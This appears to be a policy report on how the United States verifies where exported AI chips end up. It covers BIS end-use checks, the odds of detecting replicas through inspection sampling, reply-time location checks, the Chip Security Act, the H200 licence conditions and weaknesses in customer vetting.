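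The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) has the most useful public results, because they mainly concern diversion through third countries. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS refused licences for sensitive goods bound for Russia or Belarus, so its staff checked for shipments that buyers in other countries might send on to them. Officers made 676 of these checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023.

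| Rating | Meaning | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer is using the item as the rules require | 544 | 80% |
| Unfavourable | The officer found signs of a violation, such as goods in the wrong place | 38 | 6% |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, for example because the buyer refused access or could not be found | 94 | 14% |

One check in five therefore failed to clear the buyer. The rate of diversion could be lower, because BIS aims its checks at suspicious shipments and some of the unverified buyers may have been honest but badly organised. It could also be higher, because some of the 544 buyers that passed may have deceived the officer.

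The State Department has a similar programme for arms exports, called Blue Lantern. In fiscal 2025 it started checks on more than 390 exports or applications and closed more than 350 cases, 27% of them with an unfavourable result, according to a summary by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The most common reason, in 55 cases, was that the foreign party refused to cooperate. In 20 cases officials could not confirm the order or the delivery, and in nine they could not confirm that the foreign party existed.

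The 27% is not directly comparable with BIS's figures, since Blue Lantern also marks companies down for things like insecure storage. The regional results are even harder to interpret. The unfavourable rate in South and Central Asia rose from 17% to 50% in a year, but the region accounted for only about 16 new checks (4% of the total), so a few cases could explain the jump. The State Department relies primarily on the Defense Department, rather than Blue Lantern, to spot possible violations by foreign partners, and the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 incidents in February 2025, according to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025).

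### Choosing targets and following up

Officers can visit so few buyers that it matters a lot which ones they choose. Commerce's auditors found that BIS analysts searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, using spreadsheets. One analyst reviewed transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. Most of those interviewed did not say whether they used the bureau's guide to high-priority targets, and one had not heard of it. The auditors had also found inconsistent methods in 2020, and the guides BIS wrote in response explained how to enter data but not how to pick targets.

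Unfavourable checks are useful only if BIS acts on them, and it has not always done so. It is supposed to open a preliminary investigation after every unfavourable check, but it had not done so for seven of the 38. It is also supposed to put unverified buyers on an internal watch list so that their future licence applications get extra scrutiny. It left 15 of the 94 off the list and took almost two years to add one of the others. In one case, a company ignored the officer's request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended putting the company on the public Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

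Of the 642 end-use verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024, 23 had not taken place. Those 23 covered $1.75 million in goods. Managers learned this from auditors at the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, who concluded that BIS's enforcement was inadequate. BIS disputed that conclusion, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement, but agreed to monitor the checks more closely. The Office of Inspector General replied that the checks are BIS's primary means of verifying that goods have not been diverted.

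BIS also borrows staff from the International Trade Administration, another Commerce agency, whose main job is to promote American exports. An official who has spent months helping a foreign distributor buy American goods may not investigate it impartially. In a 2025 review of firearms exports, GAO found that neither agency had guidance on separating duties that might conflict.

Even a well-chosen visit needs the host country's cooperation. Analysts notify the foreign government, the company or both, and officers then arrange the visit through the US embassy and the local authorities. US officials have no general right to enter a warehouse in, for example, Malaysia, so the host government can delay or block a visit. Advance notice also gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case.

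The United States can still penalize refusal by restricting future exports to the buyer, but that threat has been weaker than it should be. BIS put none of the 29 Russia-related buyers it could not verify in fiscal 2022 on the Unverified List, and only eight of the 65 from the following year. Listing is discretionary, but analysts admitted that they should have nominated 19 more.

### How many servers does an inspector need to test?

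Suppose an officer gets into a data centre that is meant to hold 2,000 servers, and 10% of them are missing. The officer picks 30 at random from the inventory and looks for each one. The chance that all 30 are there is about 0.9 to the power of 30, or 4%, so the officer has about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. The odds would be almost the same if 10% were missing from a site with 20,000 servers, so random sampling is very efficient when inspectors can trust what they see.

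Now suppose that the operator has filled the gaps with replicas, and that a replica passes inspection 95% of the time. A single check exposes the fraud only if the officer picks a replica (10%) and then recognises it (5%), which happens 0.5% of the time. Over 30 checks the chance of success is:

1 − 0.995³⁰ ≈ 14%

| How often a replica passes | Chance of detection with 10 checks | With 30 checks | With 60 checks |
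|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 65% | 96% | Over 99% |
| Half the time | 40% | 79% | 95% |
| 95% of the time | 5% | 14% | 26% |

Doubling the checks from 30 to 60 raises the last figure only to 26%, and the officer would need about 630 to get back to 96%. Ten checks that no replica could pass would be more likely to detect diversion than 200 that replicas usually pass.

The actual chance of detection could be lower, because the calculation assumes that an officer has an independent chance of spotting each replica. The replicas are likely to resemble one another, so an officer who accepts the first will probably accept the rest. If only one officer in 20 could recognise a replica, the chance of detection would never exceed 5%, however many servers an officer tested.

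Officials also learn very little when a buyer passes a weak inspection. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a buyer has replaced all its servers with replicas. If the inspection would miss this 95% of the time and the buyer passes, the chance falls only to about 19%.

To make visits harder to stage, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors check the identities of the people they meet against a list submitted in advance, examine labels for tampering and confirm that the equipment works. The strongest test is to switch a chip on and verify its identity using its built-in cryptographic key, which a copied sticker cannot reproduce. These tests take time, and officers making 135 visits a year have little time for them. BIS might therefore catch more diversion by using some of its new officers to allow longer visits instead of more visits.

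### Alternatives to a site visit

Avellar and Grunewald compare site visits with five other ways of confirming where chips are. They chose methods that governments or companies could introduce within about a year.

| Method | What happens | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | An auditor traces a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records | Low | Not invasive |
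| Site visit | Inspectors go to the data centre and check serial numbers | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Inspectors watch through secure cameras installed on site | Medium | Relatively invasive, but only for setup |
| Directed video walkthrough | Staff carry a camera where the auditor tells them to go | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | The owner has to send in a particular chip at short notice | High | Relatively invasive |
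| Reply time | Trusted servers measure how quickly a chip answers | High | Not invasive |

The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement, not on trials in which people tried to cheat each method. A rating of "high" does not correspond to any particular detection rate.

Document checks get the lowest rating because people can forge documents and companies can hide behind complicated ownership. Tracing every resale would also involve too many firms and countries. Avellar and Grunewald think document checks are most useful for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to barred customers.

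Video is cheaper than a visit, but software can now generate convincing fake video in real time. An auditor can make faking harder with requests that nobody could have prepared for, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Cameras can also sign their footage cryptographically, so that the auditor knows which device recorded it.

Return requests would let BIS check chips without sending inspectors. BIS would choose a serial number at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The disruption may be limited, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. BIS could also lend the owner a spare while it has the chip.

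The method has the same weakness as a site visit because embassy staff would have to tell the requested chip from a substitute. They would need training and secure storage. Avellar and Grunewald propose starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is less favourable to return requests. It judges each method on accuracy, security, repeatability and how well its results can be verified. It considers reply-time checks more robust than mailed-in chips or video, and recommends using them with physical inspections to follow up leads.

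All of these methods work much better if the inspector knows what should be on site, and BIS often does not. Its licence applications and export filings record what a company has received over time, not what it holds now, and most buyers have no duty to keep an inventory for BIS. An inspector without an inventory may still notice that a building is far too small for the chips its owner has bought, but could easily miss smaller losses.

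### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors had inventories to check against, but they still missed most of Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and where it is. IAEA inspectors visit those places to measure the material and check that none has gone to make weapons. At the time, inspections concentrated on declared facilities, while Iraq pursued a bomb outside the declared programme.

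According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite the inspections. Inspectors could have measured all the material at the declared sites correctly and still reached the wrong conclusion about the country, so taking more samples there would not have helped.

The failure led governments to strengthen the system. The IAEA began assessing a state's nuclear activities as a whole, using information from many sources, and many states accepted rules that made it easier to inspect suspicious undeclared sites. Tips from national intelligence agencies help the IAEA decide where to look. Baker found no known major failure where the strengthened system applied, although undiscovered violations would not appear in that record.

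Inspectors who visit a declared data centre can discover that servers are missing, but they cannot detect undeclared chips that the owner bought through other companies. An owner could keep one well-run site for inspectors and divert what its other companies buy. To catch this, officials would have to compare purchases, customs records and data-centre capacity across the whole group of companies. A comparison of this kind first drew investigators' attention to Megaspeed.

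Chip inspectors have one advantage over nuclear inspectors because only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips, while uranium can come from an undeclared mine. If those companies reported every serial number and buyers reported every resale, officials could start from a nearly complete list of chips instead of the sites that owners chose to declare. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a central register of this kind, but warn that chips re-exported from third countries would be hard to cover without help from foreign governments.

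### Locating a chip by its reply time

A register shows where a chip should be, and the chip can help confirm whether it is there. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a signal can reach a point no more than 100 km away for each millisecond of its round trip.

Suppose a trusted "landmark" server in Kuala Lumpur sends a message to a chip, and the chip signs its reply with its built-in key. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 km of the server. That rules out Hong Kong, which is about 2,500 km away, but not Singapore, so a second landmark there might be needed to tell whether the chip is in the right country.

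A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply could be in Hong Kong, or in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. The method can confirm that a chip is near its declared location, but not that it is in China. Someone has to investigate the chips that reply slowly or not at all.

Checking reply times would have made the alleged Super Micro deception harder. Dummy servers that didn't work could not have signed a reply. Replies from the real servers, if sent from China, would have arrived too slowly for the declared address.

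Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is about 4% of what BIS has requested for enforcement in 2027. CSET's researchers call the cost feasible but "non-trivial". Investigating the leads would cost extra.

The largest blind spot is the period between shipment and installation. A chip in a box or a warehouse has no power or network connection, so it cannot respond to a check, and smugglers usually divert servers before anyone installs them. The regulator would learn of the problem only when the chip failed to report from its declared site, perhaps weeks later. A deadline for the first report would reveal diversion sooner, although construction delays would cause some false alarms.

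Attackers could also interfere with the timing or take control of a landmark server. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing more landmarks near high-risk countries to make such attacks harder. Like any location check, this one does not identify the user.

### Can the industry do it?

Researchers have built a rudimentary version of this system for Nvidia's H100. Nvidia is developing software that estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The software will reportedly start with its newer Blackwell chips, and Nvidia describes it as opt-in. It could help an honest data centre keep track of its equipment, but a smuggler would leave it switched off.

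In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the proposed requirements for compulsory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the requirements, says that Nvidia's representatives were more confident in private. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays an interview with MIT Technology Review in which Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

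The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the requirements, points out that Nvidia itself has called location software "technically feasible to develop". It also objects to the trade associations' demand for proof at global scale before any rule takes effect, arguing that nobody will deploy the system globally without a rule.

That is a fair answer to the claim that tracking may be impossible, but it doesn't settle how well tracking would work against people who can make millions of dollars by defeating it. A prototype shows that a chip can report its position when nobody tampers with it, whereas smugglers will try to make chips report false positions. The CSET researchers expect location checks to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but think policymakers have paid too little attention to the checks' shortcomings. They recommend letting companies try different methods before BIS makes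 any one of them compulsory.

They also want a single body to track where each chip belongs, even after several resales, and an independent operator to run the servers. Nvidia would have a conflict of interest if it ran the servers, because it might have to report its own customers.

### The Chip Security Act

The industry association was opposing the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, the bill's sponsor.

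The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether someone had illegally diverted a chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections and company attestations as alternatives to a reply-time check, and Commerce would decide which to require.

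Whether the law relies on attestations or inspections would largely determine what it achieves. An attestation is a company's own statement about where its chips are, and front companies in earlier cases readily signed false ones. Inspections could be much better, but Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits. Rehman has no legal training and was reading a draft that may change, but the objection is still a good one, because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. Commerce could address this by making the visits random or giving very short notice.

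Supporters hope to pass the bill as part of the annual defence act, which Congress almost always approves. In July 2026, unnamed sources expected the Senate's version to include it and two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), on Senator Banks's website. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported, citing Politico. Lawmakers were still negotiating the act's contents at the time. If the bill passes with the committee's one-year deadline, the requirement may not take effect until late 2027.

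## What do licence conditions achieve?

A licence names the parties, the quantity and the use of the licensed goods, and often adds conditions that still apply after delivery. Inspectors who visit a data centre can compare what they find there with the licence. The conditions give the buyer and seller clear legal duties, but breaches may go unnoticed because most of the evidence comes from the buyer and seller themselves.

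### From application to revocation

The exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) online. Under a 1995 executive order, BIS has nine days to decide the case alone or refer it to the Defense, State and Energy Departments, which then have 30 days to respond. If they disagree, a committee chaired by a Commerce official decides, and a department that objects can appeal to more senior officials. The process is supposed to take no more than 90 days.

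A licence usually lasts four years. The exporter has to tell the other parties which conditions apply to them, keep records for five years and file any reports that BIS requires. BIS can change, suspend or revoke the licence without notice. Revocation stops further shipments, but it doesn't bring back goods that have already arrived.

BIS is also responsible for verifying compliance abroad, and its record is poor. In a 2004 review, the Government Accountability Office found that officials on post-shipment visits often did not check the licence conditions. Many lacked the technical training to judge compliance, and some buyers did not know what the conditions were. Over three years, Commerce completed visits for 428 of the 7,680 licences it approved for countries of concern, or about 6%. The review is old, but BIS still has far too few officers to monitor the goods it licenses. Exporters can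 also use a genuine licence to send goods to someone other than the licensed buyer, as when MKS's staff in Shanghai shipped gauges under other customers' licences.

When BIS finds a violation, it can most easily penalise companies that do business in the West. In January 2026 a European company paid $1.5 million because its Chinese subsidiary had passed chipmaking items to a factory on the Entity List, according to Morrison Foerster. The goods never left China, so customs checks could not have stopped the transfer.

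### Approval in advance

Reviewing every shipment is slow, so BIS also approves some foreign buyers in advance. In June 2007 it created the validated-end-user programme for China. A facility could receive specified items without a licence for each shipment if it showed a record of purely civilian work and agreed to on-site reviews by US officials.

BIS approved the first five companies that October. Three months later, the Wisconsin Project's *In China We Trust?* argued that two had close links to China's military industry. BHA Aerospace made aircraft parts and belonged partly to Boeing and another American company, but also to a Chinese state group that built military aircraft. The owners of Shanghai Hua Hong NEC, a chipmaker, included a state electronics group with military business.

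The Wisconsin Project did not single out SMIC, another chipmaker among the five, in the same way. In December 2020 BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, citing the company's dealings with Chinese military industry. This doesn't prove that SMIC misused anything it had received under the programme. But a company's owners and customers can change a lot in 13 years, and officials have fewer occasions to reassess a company that no longer has to apply for each shipment.

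BIS later used the programme for foreign-owned chip factories in China. In August 2025 it announced it would withdraw approval from Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants at the end of the year. This was a serious threat because a chip factory constantly needs new tools and spare parts. A data centre that has received all its servers can keep running them for years after losing its approval, so revocation is a weaker sanction unless the owner wants to expand.

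In October 2024 BIS opened a version of the programme to data centres in other countries. Applicants had to describe their customers, security and supply chain. Approved data centres had to keep an inventory log of their chips and report to BIS twice a year. With the log, inspectors would have had a list of the chips, which they often lack.

The data-centre programme had little time to work. BIS does not appear to have approved any facility before January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule replaced the programme with two new categories of approved operator. In May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce the rule. Parts of it were still in the regulations in August 2026, but BIS has relied on individual licences. In November 2025, for example, Commerce authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security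 and reporting requirements.

### The H200 rule

China itself has become the main test of how far conditions can make a risky sale acceptable. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips there, and began to judge applications case by case. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) sets out the conditions.

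The rule covers chips with a processing performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The score is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800.

The exporter has to supply evidence or assurances on several points before it can ship.

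| Condition | What BIS receives | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to China stay within 50% of US sales of the same chip | The exporter's sales figures | Where the chips go after delivery |
| An independent US laboratory tests each shipment | A certificate based on a sample of chips | Anything that happens after the test |
| The recipient screens its customers | A description of its procedures | Whether staff follow them |
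| The recipient discloses remote users in China and six other countries, or with parent companies there | A list of names | Users hiding behind a front company |
| A recipient that rents out the chips does not pass on models trained on them without permission | An assurance obtained through the exporter | A secret copy |
| The site is physically secure | A description of its security | False or outdated details |

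BIS commits to routinely confirming the "relevant elements" of these certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate". It could therefore visit sites or demand usage records, but the rule sets no minimum number of visits.

The volume cap is the easiest condition to verify because American companies hold the sales records. Nvidia can sell China up to half as many H200s as American customers have bought since the chip's launch. Because the count runs from the launch, the limit rises with American purchases and never falls. The cap can limit China's total supply from legal sales, but it does not prevent an approved buyer from handing its chips to a barred one.

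The laboratory test has a similarly narrow purpose. It ends before the chip leaves the country, and it can show that the chip is no more powerful than the exporter claims. This would catch a more powerful chip sold under the wrong name. The laboratory chooses the sample, must be headquartered in the United States and cannot have a stake in the sale.

Testing also brings the chips, which are mostly made in Taiwan, into the United States, where the government can tax them. The day after BIS released the rule, the president imposed a 25% tariff on such chips (Mayer Brown, 2026). The tariff raises money but does not verify anything. By making legal chips more expensive, it could encourage some smuggling, though probably not much. With the full tariff, a chip with a list price of $30,000 would cost $37,500, which is still less than the $45,000 to $60,000 it would cost at the mark-ups Epoch AI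 suggests for smuggled chips.

### How BIS applied the conditions

In November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power under export-control law to publish the licence records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the law's history. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to sell 3,444,160 of the chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868 across 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). That is about 26%, though BIS may not have finished reviewing the rest. Nvidia asked to send 445,000 to Tencent alone, and BIS approved 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries.

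To ship all the approved chips without exceeding the cap, Nvidia and AMD would need to have sold about 1.76 million of the two models to American customers. Shipping everything they asked for would have required sales of almost 6.9 million.

Who the buyers are is more awkward for BIS than the number of chips approved. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, although Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that some approved buyers were added only after BIS had cleared their licences. The rule bars military end users as the export regulations define them, and companies on the Pentagon's list do not automatically meet that definition. The approvals therefore did not necessarily break the rule, but they rest on a judgement that a large technology company will keep its civilian and military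 customers apart, which an outside inspector would find very hard to confirm.

The review may also have been hurried. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). He sometimes did so over other agencies' objections, according to a summary by Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*.

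BIS cleared a company called New Matrix to build H200s into servers, which made it an intermediary rather than the final user. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), the Turkish edition of a New York Times investigation, describes a visit to the company's registered address in a new industrial park on the edge of Beijing. The office was a bare shell with wires hanging where the lights should have been. The building's directory did not list the company, which was 17 months old.

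*爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026) reports that company records connected New Matrix's owner to a Chinese private equity fund that the United States had blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a cover for companies linked to the fund. In September the New York Times had found what looked like an abandoned office at another approved company, Maginfra, which analysts suspected of being an offshoot of the blacklisted server maker Inspur. Neither company answered the newspaper's questions.

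Commerce replied that it carefully assesses the national security risks of each application. It added that it had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement staff in 2026. Those figures describe enforcement in general and don't explain how New Matrix passed. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, told the New York Times she doubted whether Commerce or Nvidia was doing enough due diligence.

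If BIS had visited New Matrix's registered office before approving the licence, it would have found the office empty and had a reason to ask where the servers would be assembled. BIS rarely makes such visits. Its rule on companies at least half owned by listed parties was also suspended when it approved New Matrix, though it is unclear whether the fund's stake would have been large enough to trigger the rule. The empty office does not prove diversion, since a company can work elsewhere. No public evidence shows that chips approved for New Matrix reached a barred user, and nobody has been charged.

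There has been little opportunity so far to test the conditions after delivery. In July Kessler confirmed that Chinese companies had bought some H200s but said there had been "very few shipments" compared with the number licensed, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported in May that Beijing had told its technology companies to wait. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. China's reluctance has probably limited these sales more than any American condition.

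### Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad

Under the H200 rule, BIS will consider an application to send H200s to a Chinese company's data centre in China, but it still presumes that it will refuse an application to send them to the same company's subsidiary in Malaysia. In May 2026 it emerged that some sellers might not have been applying for licences for such subsidiaries.

That month BIS published guidance stating that advanced chips need a licence if the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is located. A spokesperson said the requirement had been in place since 2023 (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*).

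The confusion over whether sellers had to check who owned a buyer started with the AI Diffusion Rule. The 2023 rules already required this of sellers in most countries, but the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement made the narrower 2023 requirement seem redundant. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, a company could conclude that neither applied. BIS maintains that the 2023 requirement had continued throughout.

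BIS has the better argument about what it intended. Its H200 rule, published four months before the guidance, expressly kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which would make little sense if nobody needed to apply for a licence. But that passage is mainly about how officials should judge an application, so a reseller checking whether it had to apply could have missed the implication. BIS took about a year to clear up the question.

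Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because Commerce had already told it of the requirement by letter. BIS can use an "is-informed" letter to tell one company that it needs a licence for certain items without issuing a general rule. This is quick, but a distributor or server builder that never received the letter may not know its terms.

A source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had moved through the gap. If so, unclear wording may have let through a number of chips comparable to the total that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China by the end of 2025. But this is one anonymous estimate, and some buyers may have obtained licences or bought chips that did not need them. Epoch's figure would not include the chips that moved through the gap if they stayed outside China.

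The guidance does not require data centres to stop using or servicing the chips they already have. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, pointed out another gap, which is that chip factories such as TSMC's no longer have to make extra checks that the advanced chips they produce are not for Chinese shell companies. In August the House Select Committee on China (2026) thanked Kessler for the guidance but urged BIS to make chipmakers investigate their customers properly.

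### Malaysia's permits and Singapore's fraud charges

American conditions are easier to enforce if the country holding the chips has its own rules. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit for the export, transhipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. Under a catch-all provision in its Strategic Trade Act, a company that knows or reasonably suspects that an unlisted item will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving it.

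Thirty days' notice is enough time to check a buyer or ask Washington about it. But a smuggler who labels servers as something else will not file a notice, so customs officers still have to find the shipment. They found one in October 2026 that had been declared as electric components, but it was worth only about 0.4% of the gap between Malaysia's and China's trade figures. The permit also applies only when chips move, so it does not cover remote use.

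Singapore's best-known case relies on fraud law. The government does not generally enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it can prosecute people for lying to a supplier. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men over servers from Dell and Super Micro that had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. The men had allegedly told the suppliers that the servers would go only to the authorised end users. The police put the value of the transactions at about $390 million.

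To win a fraud case, prosecutors have to prove that the buyer lied, but not that the servers reached China, which they might be unable to prove without evidence from abroad. If the supplier never asks who will use the servers, prosecutors have no lie to prosecute. A signed end-user statement is therefore worth demanding even when the seller cannot verify it, because it can later become evidence in a country that does not enforce American export law.

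Since November 2026 BIS's own licensing requirement has covered both countries, so it can now attach conditions to shipments that previously went there freely.

### Could strict conditions drive partners to China?

The main argument against heavier conditions is that buyers will find another supplier. When BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, it said the rule could hinder American innovation and complicate relations with partner countries. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had argued that countries facing limits would look elsewhere and that China would benefit. Brookings, an American think tank, has published a broader version of the argument, warning policymakers not to endanger American companies' advantage in the global chip market by trying to keep China in a "technological box".

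Licence conditions burden companies, though estimates of the burden can be hard to believe. BIS expected the H200 rule to bring 100 extra applications a year and 28.3 hours of additional paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns exporters that even collecting the information needed to apply will cost money. Delay may be worse than paperwork for a foreign data centre operator, which may be paying for a finished building while it waits for chips.

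But a buyer can switch only if the other supplier has chips to sell. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for customers in China. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is still a tiny fraction of Nvidia's. BIS has also made switching legally risky. Its guidance of May 2025 created a presumption that dealing in certain Chinese-linked AI chips violates American export controls, as Morrison Foerster explains.

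Partners' behaviour so far mostly supports that reply. G42 said in 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware to protect its access to American technology. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

The argument would be stronger if Huawei could make enough chips to export in quantity, but even then it would apply more to some conditions than to others. The operator of a well-run data centre already knows which chips it owns, so sending BIS an inventory twice a year should take little effort. The operator would have a much better reason to consider Huawei if it had to wait months for a licence, or could not tell from the rules whether it needed one.

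## How well does vetting of resellers and customers work?

A licence condition binds the buyer named on the licence, and an inspector goes to the address that buyer has given. If that buyer is a front company, neither the condition nor the inspection reaches the real customer. Vetting should prevent this by establishing, before anything ships, who the buyer is and whether it is buying for itself.

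Avellar and Grunewald report that exporters currently mostly collect documents. Exporters ask for a name and address, an incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements, and some check the answers against the local company register. Avellar and Grunewald would require more in high-risk cases, but they rate even this fuller vetting as only moderately effective because a sophisticated buyer can evade it.

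### What goes into a vetting file

Suppose the Dutch distributor in the hypothetical sale asks the Malaysian reseller for a full file on its customer. The smuggler can present a company set up for the purpose or an older one they have bought.

| Step | What the seller collects | How a new company gets through | How a purchased company gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Legal name, registration number, address, directors | The registration is genuine, though recent | The registration is genuine and years old |
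| Owners | Parent companies, shareholders and their percentages | A nominee holds the shares | A nominee buys the shares, and older records still show the previous owner |
| List screening | Any matches with government lists of restricted parties | Officials have never heard of it | It has a clean record |
| Fit with the business | Declared use, compared with accounts and filings | It calls itself an AI cloud start-up, which could explain almost any order | It already rents out servers |
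| Site and power | Address, lease and a statement that the site can run the servers | It forges a lease or borrows someone else's site | It has a real site but buys more than the site can hold |

The hardest step is usually finding the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, even if the register names someone else. Customers can also falsify the records they submit, so Avellar and Grunewald would have auditors with local expertise check them. They rate comparing the order with the customer's business as the weakest check. It might catch a biology laboratory that orders a surprising amount of computing power, but a moderately well-funded smuggler can set up or buy a company whose business justifies the order.

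Access to enough power is harder to fake. An eight-chip server of the H100 generation can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the 250 servers in the hypothetical sale need about 2.5 megawatts before cooling. No ordinary office has that much power, so the front company would have to name a real data centre, whose operator the distributor could call. But the company can give the same 3-megawatt site to three suppliers. If each sells it 250 servers, each supplier's file looks sound, and only someone who saw all three orders would notice that the site can run about a third of the servers.

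When a warning sign appears, the seller should hold the order, ask for an explanation, and check it with someone the customer does not control. The Karni and Super Micro cases suggest that sellers tend to neglect that last step.

Most flagged customers also turn out to be honest. Suppose a distributor has 1,000 customers, ten of which are front companies, and its checks flag eight of the ten and 5% of the honest customers. About 50 of the 58 flagged customers would be honest. After hearing so many honest explanations, staff may be too ready to accept a false one.

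### Names that are not on a list

A seller screens its customer against the Entity List, the Treasury's sanctions lists, the Denied Persons List of people who have lost their export privileges, the Unverified List and the Military End-User List. Software does this in seconds, but it catches only names that officials have already listed. Innovia, a supplier to Iran's weapons makers, was in business for about eight years before the Treasury sanctioned it, so a seller that screened it correctly in 2018 would have found no match.

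Some commercial platforms go further and use corporate filings to connect an unlisted company with a listed owner. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a platform with old or incomplete data will miss the companies that hide their ownership best. They suggest that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may eventually have to accredit the platforms.

The rule that BIS published in September 2025 would have automatically extended the restrictions on listed parties to any foreign company in which they together hold at least 50%, directly or through other companies. For example, if a Malaysian data-centre company belonged 30% to one listed Chinese firm, 25% to another and 45% to its Malaysian founder, the listed stakes would add up to 55%. A seller would then have had to treat the company as if it were on the list itself.

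BIS suspended the rule in November 2025 for a year. Just before the year ended, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The notice gives the dates and legal authority but no reason. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce. If so, the rule's future may depend more on trade talks than on whether it would catch smugglers.

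The suspension matters less for AI chips than it seems to, because sellers already need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is. The November 2026 rule on data centres uses a similar test. The gap is in companies like the Malaysian one, where Chinese firms together hold most of the shares but none has a majority, so it is unclear whether the company has a Chinese parent.

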